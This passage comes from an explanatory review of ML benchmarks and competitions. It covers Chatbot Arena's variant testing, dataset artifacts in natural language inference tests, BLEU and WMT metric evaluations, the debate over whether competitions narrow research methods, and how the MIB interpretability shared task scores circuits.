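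Arena replied that the bias vanishes quickly as new votes arrive after a model's release. It promised to state openly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes work like Kaggle's private test sets, so waiting for them is a reasonable remedy for luck. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public response had ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the ones that scored poorly.

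Fresh votes can't correct for a model tailored to Arena's voters. After the Llama 4 release, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies can also learn from the prompts that voters send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%.

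Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena data by training three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model on 23.5% of a set of Arena-style prompts, while the version with 70% Arena data in its training mix won on 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Another language model judged the answers, so the experiment does not show how much human voters' preferences would have changed. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but the results from the two identical entries and the training experiment don't depend on their view of the organisers.

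These results do not contradict the Kaggle findings. Kaggle entrants all get the same kind of feedback and are finally tested on cases they got no feedback on, whereas Arena gave some companies more attempts and more data than others. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time and permanently publishing every score. Publishing the scores would also help statisticians correct for the winner's curse, because the correction that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026 re-ranks the entries on a leaderboard and can't account for attempts that nobody outside the company knows about.

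## Language tasks won without the intended skill

If a test's question writers left clues to the answers, a new test set made the same way will contain those clues too. To find them, researchers had to change the test. They hid part of each question, wrote cases on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or rebalanced the data so that a clue no longer helped.

Much of this work concerned natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

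### Answering with half the question

In natural language inference, the right label depends on how a premise and a hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should be little help. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

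The clues came from shortcuts crowdworkers took. To contradict a photo caption, they often used a word like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or purpose. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this by giving "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in SNLI.

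An input-ablation baseline like this one shows how high a system can score without the intended skill, but not whether systems given both sentences rely on the clues. To look for evidence of this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the system did use the clues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is a respectable score on examples where the clues mislead, so the system had learned something else too. The three systems kept the same order on the hard part, so the clues had inflated their scores without changing their ranking.

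Discarding the easy examples would not solve the problem. If the organisers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead.

### Sentences on which the shortcut fails

Some shortcuts use both sentences, so hiding the premise can't reveal them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A system could therefore do well by guessing entailment whenever the words overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to catch systems that do this. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

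- **Any sentence made from the premise's words is true.** This fails when "The doctor was paid by the actor" becomes "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Any unbroken run of words in the premise is true.** This fails when "The doctor near the actor danced" becomes "The actor danced".
- **Any complete clause or phrase in the premise is true.** This fails when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" becomes "The artist slept".

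For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did better than the others on some sentence types but got 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

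A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a system that is nearly always wrong must be following some rule, and its errors show which one. People did not make the same errors. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy whether or not the shortcut worked, and three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. After this, BERT did very well on HANS, but its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that ignored who did what to whom and one that usually got it right therefore had nearly the same score on the standard test. The improvement on HANS also suggests that the training data was much of the problem. MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted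 it.

HANS tests only for shortcuts its designers thought of, and a system can learn its templates too. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them well but got 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. It may have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, answering "not entailed" whenever the premise is passive.

### An argument task that fell to chance

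Each case in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a 2018 shared task, has a claim, a reason and two candidate statements, one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

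Only one entrant scored above 60% on the task, where guessing gives 50%. Niven and Kao (2019) then tested BERT in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, and the best of 20 runs reached 77%, compared with an average of 80% for untrained people. The result looked too good because the task seems to need world knowledge that nobody had supplied.

Niven and Kao first hid the claim and the reason, leaving BERT only the two candidate statements. Its best run still reached 71% accuracy. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of cases, only one of the statements contains it, and choosing that statement is right 61% of the time. A much simpler model that adds up word vectors reached 61% in its best run without seeing the claim or the reason. Most of the original entrants had therefore done no better than this model did with half of the question missing.

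Niven and Kao neutralised the cues by adding a copy of every test case with the claim negated and the right answer switched. Each pair of statements appears twice, with opposite answers, so a system that uses only the statements must get exactly half right. BERT, still trained on the original claims, averaged 50% on this expanded test and reached 53% at best.

This is strong evidence that BERT's near-human score came from cues. Niven and Kao go further and conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The experiment does not quite establish that, because a model with weak understanding and a much stronger preference for certain words would choose the same statement in both twins and also score 50%. The result also leaves open whether BERT could have learned the skill from better data, since the cues still helped predict the right answers in the training set.

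The task's creators had come close to finding the problem. In an experiment reported in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), they added mirrored cases to the training data but not to the test data. The neural models then did no better than guessing, which the creators took as a sign that nobody could solve the task from the words alone. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the mirrored cases had cancelled the word cues the models were learning.

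All these scores come from models from 2019 or earlier, which were tiny by current standards. A current language model learns from far more than one crowdsourced dataset, so it is less likely to adopt that dataset's shortcuts. The experiments are still useful as evidence about test scores, but not as a guide to what language models can do.

### BLEU and its blind spots

The formula that scores the answers can also reward the wrong thing. Machine translation is a good example because a sentence has many correct translations, and human judges are slow and expensive. Papineni and colleagues proposed a cheap substitute, BLEU, in 2002. It compares a translation with a human reference translation by counting matching words and runs of words:

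BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. B is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and smaller otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few safe words.

Suppose the reference is "the actor was paid by the judge", and two systems translate the same source sentence:

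| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the judge was paid by the actor | 7/7 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.54 |
| the judge paid the actor | 5/5 | 2/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The first translation reverses the meaning but scores 0.54, while the second is correct but scores zero. Like the systems that failed HANS, BLEU treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, so zeros are rare and some errors average out.

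### Making the metrics compete

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run competitions since 2006. One ranks translation systems, with human annotators marking errors and giving scores. Another tests metrics by having them score the same translations and checking how well their scores agree with the annotators'. One simple measure of agreement is how often the metric and the annotators rank the same system higher, across all pairs of systems. Guessing would give about 50%.

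The 2025 competition compared 48 metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU, a word-matching metric, ordered 77% of pairs of translation systems correctly on the 14 language pairs with reference translations. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that the organisers asked for a score, got 85%. COMET-22, a neural network trained on past human ratings, got 70%. This was a surprise because trained metrics had beaten word matching in recent years.

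The organisers also entered input-ablation baselines, which they call sentinels. One rates a translation without using the source text or the reference, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right. It ordered 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 52% for COMETKiwi, a published metric that does use the source text.

Lavie and colleagues suspected that some translation systems had been tuned to the neural metrics, which would make those metrics overrate them. They repeated the analysis with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way. On the competition's official measure of agreement, which also accounts for how certain each comparison is, COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while BLEU stayed at 0.77. This fits their suspicion, but the smaller group was mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so it differed in other ways too. The sentinel that is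 given only the translation also improved, from 0.57 to 0.68.

### Translations tuned to a metric

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that gives clearer evidence of what tuning does. One language model produced 128 candidate translations of each text, and a metric was used to pick one. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the metric scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references, and the candidate with the best average score is selected. The translator stays the same, so any change in quality comes from the selection.

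Selecting translations with the neural metric MetricX cut the average error score from 1.58 to 0.66, as measured by MetricX itself. Scores on some other neural metrics also improved, while BLEU fell from 26 to 18 on a 100-point scale. Kovacs and colleagues then had human raters mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By these ratings, translations selected with a single metric were no better overall than the model's ordinary output. Checking with a different neural metric would therefore not have exposed the problem, though many researchers had assumed it would.

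Averaging the rankings of many different metrics worked better. Human raters found significantly fewer errors in translations selected this way than in the ordinary output. Tuning to metrics can produce real gains, but human judges have to confirm them. Using language models as judges doesn't remove the need for human ones. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) tested two such models and found that the translations each one selected scored higher on its own scale but lower on every specialised translation metric.

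The 2025 WMT translation competition showed how much optimising for metrics can affect a ranking. In August the organisers released a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, to help teams write their papers. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first for all but one language pair. Its developers had used two metrics as a training signal, both closely related to metrics in the ranking.

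Human annotators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs they judged (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The table compares the two systems on four of the pairs. An automatic rank of 1 is best, and human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
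|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Serbian | 1.0 | 92.2 | 3.0 | 94.2 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

The collapse in Egyptian Arabic scores probably has little to do with tuning. Annotators scored nine systems below 4 on that pair, and systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that many metrics can't detect. The drop was modest in other language pairs. Annotators placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top seven for 13 of the 16 pairs, and it was the best small open system for 10. The metrics were right that the system was good, but they overstated its lead and were not a reliable way to pick the winner.

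### Harder tests and public correction

One response to easy or flawed tests is to build harder ones. For 2025, the WMT organisers chose difficult documents using a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. This model, a version of one of the sentinel baselines from the metrics competition, can't judge a translation but proved useful for finding texts that are hard to translate. Stories, which were too few to filter this way, received the highest human scores.

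In adversarial data collection, people write examples that they hope a model will get wrong, other people check the answers, and the organisers train a stronger model for the next round. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this to language inference over three rounds. After training on the new data, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 71.3% on the first round's test but only about 43% on the second and third. With the premises hidden, it scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so seeing the premise hardly helped on the later rounds.

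The paper explains the low scores by saying that the later tests were too difficult for the models of the time. The scores were also low partly because the writers in those rounds were trying to fool versions of RoBERTa. CASP creates a similar effect by seeking out targets on which AlphaFold3 struggles. The new examples were still useful for training. After training on about 163,000 of them, RoBERTa matched the score of about 86% on MultiNLI that BERT had reached with 943,000 conventional examples. However, RoBERTa was the stronger model, so the data can't fully explain this result.

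Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often label model-written hypotheses without the premises. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests the models' hypotheses contain similar clues.

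Other researchers change the training rather than the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to examples a hypothesis-only model can answer. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. But models can also use the clues to score well on SNLI's test set, so accuracy there is a poor measure of the benefit of ignoring them.

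All these discoveries can be seen as a success for public competitions, because outsiders had the data, the answers and often the systems they needed to find the flaws. Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, co-wrote the 2018 paper that exposed its clues. A company that tests its models on private data may have the same problems, but nobody outside the company could find them.

The argument is sound, but public correction can be slow. SNLI appeared in 2015, three years before Gururangan and colleagues concluded that progress on it had been overestimated. They found the clues with an off-the-shelf text classifier. The organisers of any competition, including one for interpretability methods, could run this check before releasing the data.

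## Whether competitions narrow the range of methods

Kenneth Church's 2011 complaint that statistical methods had left little room for anything else in language research was one participant's impression. Other researchers have since looked for narrowing in publication records by tracking the topics authors write about, the datasets they use and the methods they mention. These measures only approximate the variety of methods in use, and each can change for reasons unrelated to competitions.

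### Authors who followed the government evaluations

Between 1989 and 1994 the US government sponsored two series of competitions in language research. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), systems read texts and filled in templates about the events described, and only groups that entered could attend. ATIS tested systems that answered spoken questions about flights. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) examined how these programmes changed computational linguistics, using about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors.

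Anderson and colleagues identified what people worked on with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers and treats each group as a topic. Two senior researchers named the topics and discarded those without a real subject, which left 73. For every year from 1980 to 2008, the team counted how many people wrote on both topics in each pair. The pattern was similar throughout the competition years, 1989 to 1994, and different before and after.

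Before the competitions, authors had moved mostly between early work on language understanding and classic linguistic subjects such as syntax. Many then moved into the government's topics, such as flights and event templates, and some went on to evaluation methods and statistical techniques. The concentration on the government's topics was temporary, since the field largely stopped publishing on them when the competitions ended, but the move towards statistical methods lasted.

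Anderson and colleagues also measured how many authors stayed in the field:

retention = authors who published in both of two successive three-year periods / authors who published in either

Retention is the number of people who published in both of two periods divided by the number who published in either. If 100 people publish in the first period, 120 in the second and 55 in both, retention is 55/165, or 0.33. Retention jumped when the competitions began and fell when they ended, but stayed above its earlier level. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 were speech recognition researchers. Sixteen of these did not publish in the collection after the competitions, and the other nine stayed, mostly by moving towards language topics.

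These results show an influx of people and a change of direction, but they can't separate the effect of the competitions from the effect of their funding. DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend its workshops, and Anderson and colleagues attribute the jump in retention to funding. Topic models sort papers by vocabulary, so they can group two quite different methods under one topic if authors describe them in similar words.

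### Concentration on a few datasets

Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied dataset use in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), which Koch discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They took tens of thousands of papers from Papers with Code, a website that links papers to datasets, and divided them into about 130 communities, each working on one task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

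G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of papers per dataset. If five datasets each appear in 20 papers, G is 0. If one appears in 80 papers and the other four in 5 each, G is 0.6.

Dataset use had been growing more concentrated since 2015. Datasets from about 12 of the roughly 400 institutions that had created them accounted for at least half of all use. Communities also tended to borrow datasets made for other tasks, even when they had some of their own. Language researchers did this less than others and created more datasets. Koch suggests that authors may pick a well-known dataset over a more suitable one because reviewers will recognise it.

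The Gini coefficient can rise without anyone abandoning a dataset. If the five equally popular datasets keep their 20 papers each and researchers release five more that attract one paper each, G rises from 0 to 0.45. Heavy use of one dataset also doesn't imply few methods. In CASP, for example, entrants use different methods to predict the same proteins. Koch says the study measured a risk and did not test whether the concentration had distorted progress.

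Tests can also cover a narrow range of subjects. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that the creators of prominent AI benchmarks often claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general, but mostly test science and technology, especially mathematics.

### Benchmarking and the rise of deep learning

Koch and Peterson (2024) looked at methods more directly in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues for keywords related to five approaches, to estimate how fast new papers on each appeared between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, several approaches took turns being popular. In 2013, work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began to grow rapidly, while work on the others stagnated.

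The older approaches' share of papers fell mostly because the field grew. If an approach produces 200 papers a year while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000, its share falls from 10% to 2.5% even if no one abandons it. Counting deep learning as one approach also hides the variety within it, although Koch and Peterson argue that there were essentially no major new network designs between 2017 and 2021.

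One proposed explanation is that when a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to improve the current winner slightly. Early machine learning papers also often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Benchmark tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced these plots.

But by Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarking coexisted with a healthy variety of methods for about 25 years, so benchmarking alone can't have caused the narrowing. They name several other causes. Graphics processors made large neural networks practical to train, and ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled pictures. Rival methods could not make as much use of either. Technology companies then invested far more money than governments did, and had commercial reasons to prefer a dependable way to improve results. An anonymous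 scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that improvements from more data and computing might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed".

A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, instead describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored large neural networks, and these networks were so hard to understand that researchers had little except benchmarks to judge them by. This account is easier to reconcile with the 25 years of variety, because it doesn't require benchmarks alone to have narrowed the field. It is also harder to test, because in this account benchmarking and deep learning each helped cause the other's rise.

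### Separating competition from success

The history of speech recognition is a strong argument on the other side, because a common test allowed a fair evaluation of a method that experts had rejected. Hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of probable states, had existed since the 1960s, but linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering". In 1987, DARPA compared one built by the company BBN with a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly, and it won decisively the next year against a larger field.

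Neural networks benefited in the same way. They had lost favour to other methods by the early 2000s, partly because they were slow and awkward to train. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network, AlexNet, had an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a 1989 network, but it was much larger and its creators trained it on graphics processors. Researchers might have taken longer to return to neural networks if they had relied only on expert opinion.

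Common tests also leave researchers free to choose their methods. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine learning researchers have always worked in an "anything goes" spirit, with benchmarks as the only check. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the same institute, accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they favour large companies, but says they have undeniably driven progress.

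The number of methods would probably fall after a decisive win whether the competition suppressed good alternatives or the best method simply won. Rerunning the dropped methods with the same tuning and computing power as the winner could help distinguish these explanations. If the dropped methods were just worse, they should still lose, even on measures that the competition ignored. If the competition pushed out good methods, some should do better than the winner when data is scarce or users need an explanation.

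Comparing similar tasks with and without competitions would also be useful. If the winning method's success caused the narrowing, it should spread through both groups at about the same rate. CASP is a partial test of this, because AlphaFold came to dominate the prediction of single proteins while older methods remained competitive on RNA. Both tasks were in the same competition, which suggests that the difference came from how well the methods worked. It does not show what would have happened without CASP.

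Koch and Peterson report that millions of people still use older machine learning methods where large neural networks are impractical, although research on those methods has stagnated. The research may have stagnated because benchmarks drew researchers away from methods that people need, or because the methods are mature enough to need little further work. Nobody seems to have run the comparisons that would show which explanation is right.

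### Should a young field hold competitions?

Researchers in natural language generation, who build systems that turn data into text such as weather reports, argued about whether competitions narrow the range of methods before their field had any major ones. Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz proposed a competition in 2006. In *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*, Belz and Kilgarriff (2006) described the field as shrinking and cut off from the rest of language research, with results that did not build on one another. They reviewed 17 earlier evaluation efforts and concluded that shared tasks attract people and can speed progress.

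Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition*, replied with eight reasons for caution:

1. A competition needs a standard to score against, and it is hard to define one for generated text without distorting the task.
2. Systems have different purposes, such as writing letters or answering questions, so comparing their output makes little sense.
3. Automatic metrics are unreliable. Researchers in machine translation were already questioning BLEU, their word-matching metric.
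4. Systems start from different inputs. A program that reports on the stock market might receive raw prices, or a list of important events that another program has picked out.
5. Researchers disagree about what to standardise. Even for the final step of producing sentences, some need output that includes instructions for a synthetic voice.
6. Shared components may not fit together. DARPA's Communicator programme promised researchers that they could test one part of a dialogue system without building the rest, but never managed it.
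7. Successful competitions had received millions of dollars, and generation had no obvious sponsor.
8. Any agreed input limits the theories that researchers can test, which could stifle new ideas.

Belz and Kilgarriff had partial answers to some of these. Organisers could supply naturally occurring data, such as a series of measurements, and let each team represent it in its own way. Human judges could do the scoring until better metrics existed. But their review also noted that one planned competition on sentence meaning, SEMEVAL, never took place in its original form, largely because it was too ambitious and researchers with different theories could not agree. PARSEVAL, a metric for programs that analyse grammar, had no organisation behind it, so nobody could establish a replacement when researchers stopped accepting it.

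In a contribution to the *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007), Kathleen McCoy described how a competition might exclude good work. Competitions in text summarisation used largely automatic scoring, which favoured systems that copied whole sentences over systems that wrote new ones. Entrants then reviewed other people's papers by the same standard, so researchers who wanted systems to write new sentences struggled to publish. Barbara Di Eugenio made the same complaint about reviewers. Neither gave figures for rejected papers, but the process they described could narrow a field even if nobody had to enter the competition.

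Reiter favoured shared tasks but had some of the same worries. Colleagues in search research had told him that TREC left academics with little interest in web-search methods such as Google's PageRank, which did not fit its tasks. That account is second-hand, and TREC did contribute BM25, which later worked well on web pages. Reiter recommended trying one-off competitions instead of an annual series, with several kinds of evaluation, partly to make it harder to name a winner. Another group proposed a challenge with no winner, in which systems would guide a person through a virtual world. Belz thought the risk was small because events that fail to interest people tend to "quietly go away".

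### What happened in language generation

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, looks back at the main conference on natural language generation at ten-year intervals. None of its 25 papers in 1990 had a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, many of the 37 papers were entries to shared tasks, including a task on how to refer to people and things in a text. Reiter and others had suggested this topic before the competitions began because many groups already worked on it.

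Generation researchers did not settle on one automatic metric. Reviewers came to expect BLEU scores in translation papers and a similar metric, ROUGE, in summarisation papers, but generation researchers insisted on human evaluation and published evidence that metrics were unreliable. By 2020, both of the conference's best-paper awards went to work on evaluation. The argument before the competitions may have contributed to this caution, since people on both sides had warned against relying on metrics.

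The hoped-for growth was modest. The conference had 46 papers in 2020, and Reiter notes that, unlike the largest language conference, it had not grown exponentially. In *A Comparative Evaluation Methodology for NLG in Interactive Systems*, Hastie and Belz still found no common terminology or method for evaluating generation in systems that interact with users.

There is better evidence that evaluation methods became entrenched. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) surveys twenty years of criticism of how researchers evaluate generated text and finds that improved approaches rarely become widespread. This partly bears out the sceptics' fears, but it doesn't show that good ways of generating text disappeared. Reiter's account can't show that either, because it covers one conference and does not count methods. Large language models have since transformed the field, so its present state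 is weak evidence about the effects of its early competitions.

### Evaluation before the goal is clear

The argument about premature standards has returned in machine learning, and interpretability is now one of the examples. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks make it harder for ideas to survive until someone finds a use for them. They cite neural machine translation, which researchers had tried by 1997 but became competitive only around 2014, after computing power, data and training methods had improved. They accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the method's value, but think benchmarks probably also delayed it.

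Lotfi and colleagues consider the danger greatest where researchers don't agree on what success means. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who evaluates the system, but interpretability has no settled definition, so researchers may concentrate on whatever an early metric happens to measure. The concern is serious but applies more to some interpretability claims than to others. People may disagree about what makes an explanation of a network useful, but whether disabling a particular attention head changes the network's answer is a matter of fact.

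The historical evidence is weaker than the argument. Lotfi and colleagues use only examples of ideas that survived, and they concede that nobody can observe the ones that did not. They compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a reason to value variety, but it doesn't show how much variety competitions destroy. They also credit translation researchers with developing attention, which later helped AlphaFold2. Annual translation competitions had been running since 2006, so this important new idea came from a field with a strong competitive tradition.

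They propose keeping benchmarks but adding other routes to recognition. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list. It could also choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit. By contrast, *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* calls for a single, continually updated and quality-controlled benchmarking framework. That could make scores more trustworthy but would give one set of organisers more influence over which methods look promising.

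In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes judging work by whether an idea correctly predicts how a system behaves. For example, one theory shows that an infinitely wide neural network learns according to a simple linear approximation. It predicts that real networks follow the approximation early in training, and follow it more closely the wider they are. Researchers tested this by comparing real networks with the approximation, and they didn't need a record score to do so. Small groups could afford many experiments of this kind, and would learn something about the idea if its prediction were wrong. But if researchers choose both the prediction and the experiment, they can again pick tests that suit their own methods, the problem that led interpretability researchers to want common benchmarks.

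## A competition scored by intervening on the model

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. It fixes the networks, tasks and interventions, so the people who invent a method don't choose the experiments that test it, and a program computes the score. Later that year BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on the inner workings of language models, based a shared task on MIB. Entrants claim that some part of a network does a certain job. The organisers then alter the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as the claim implies. This lets them score claims about a network even when nobody has an answer key for it.

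### Two tracks and four models

In the circuit localisation track, entrants say which components and connections carry out a task. In the causal variable localisation track, they say which part of an activation vector holds a particular variable, such as whether an addition carries a one.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are the Mary and John sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and easy and challenging sets of school science questions from a test called ARC. The causal variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the questions right, which leaves 11 pairs in the circuit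 track.

Every prompt comes with a counterfactual, an altered prompt that supplies the replacement activity for activation patching. Arad and colleagues explain that the pairing is fixed, so the organisers test every entry with the same substitutions. Private test sets decide the official score. They have 1,000 items for the Mary and John task and for each arithmetic operation, 1,188 and 586 for the two ARC sets, and only 50 for the multiple-choice task, so small differences on that task mean little.

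According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the competition ran from 14 May to 1 August 2025. Teams could submit twice a week and the private-set results went on a public leaderboard, so a team could see about 22 scores before the deadline, whereas CASP and TREC entrants see none. For each model and task, a circuit entry consisted of nine circuits, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the network's edges (the connections between components). Teams could instead upload an importance score for every edge and let the organisers derive the nine circuits from those scores.

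Teams did not have to cover every model and task. BlackboxNLP (2025) advised that broader coverage would strengthen a high-scoring entry, because the organisers and MIB's creators would judge entries on novelty as well as effectiveness.

### How the organisers score a circuit

To test a circuit C, the organisers run the network N on the original prompt but replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from the counterfactual. They then measure m, the logit of the original prompt's right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's right answer. Faithfulness compares the result with two reference points:

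faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the value for the untouched network, and m(∅) is the value when the circuit is empty and all the activity comes from the counterfactual. If m(N) is 4, m(∅) is −2 and m(C) is 2.5, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75, which means the circuit has recovered three-quarters of the difference between the two runs.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. In the same example, it would be 1.5 if m(C) were 7. This can happen because some components push the output away from the right answer, like the GPT-2 head in layer 10 whose patching had the opposite effect to the others. A circuit that leaves out such a head favors "Mary" more strongly than the full network does.

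The organisers plot faithfulness against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Three invented curves show how the two differ:

| Faithfulness of the circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
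| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| 2 at every size | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 for the smaller half of sizes, 1.5 for the larger half | 1 | 0.5 |

The circuits in the second row get the best CPR and the worst CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the parts that help a network do a task well, and CMD to explain everything the network does, including unwanted behaviour. Only CMD penalises a circuit for being better at the task than the network it describes. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard method has a CPR of 5.6 for Gemma-2 on the Mary and John task. This means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, produce more than five times the effect of Gemma-2 itself.

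Both areas also use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the score. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) objects that circuits containing half the network or more count as heavily as small ones, even though nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by that point. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that even a random ordering of components earns a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to climb to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it. People want small circuits because they are easier to understand, but these scores give only a weak incentive to find them.

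### Baselines and entries in the circuit track

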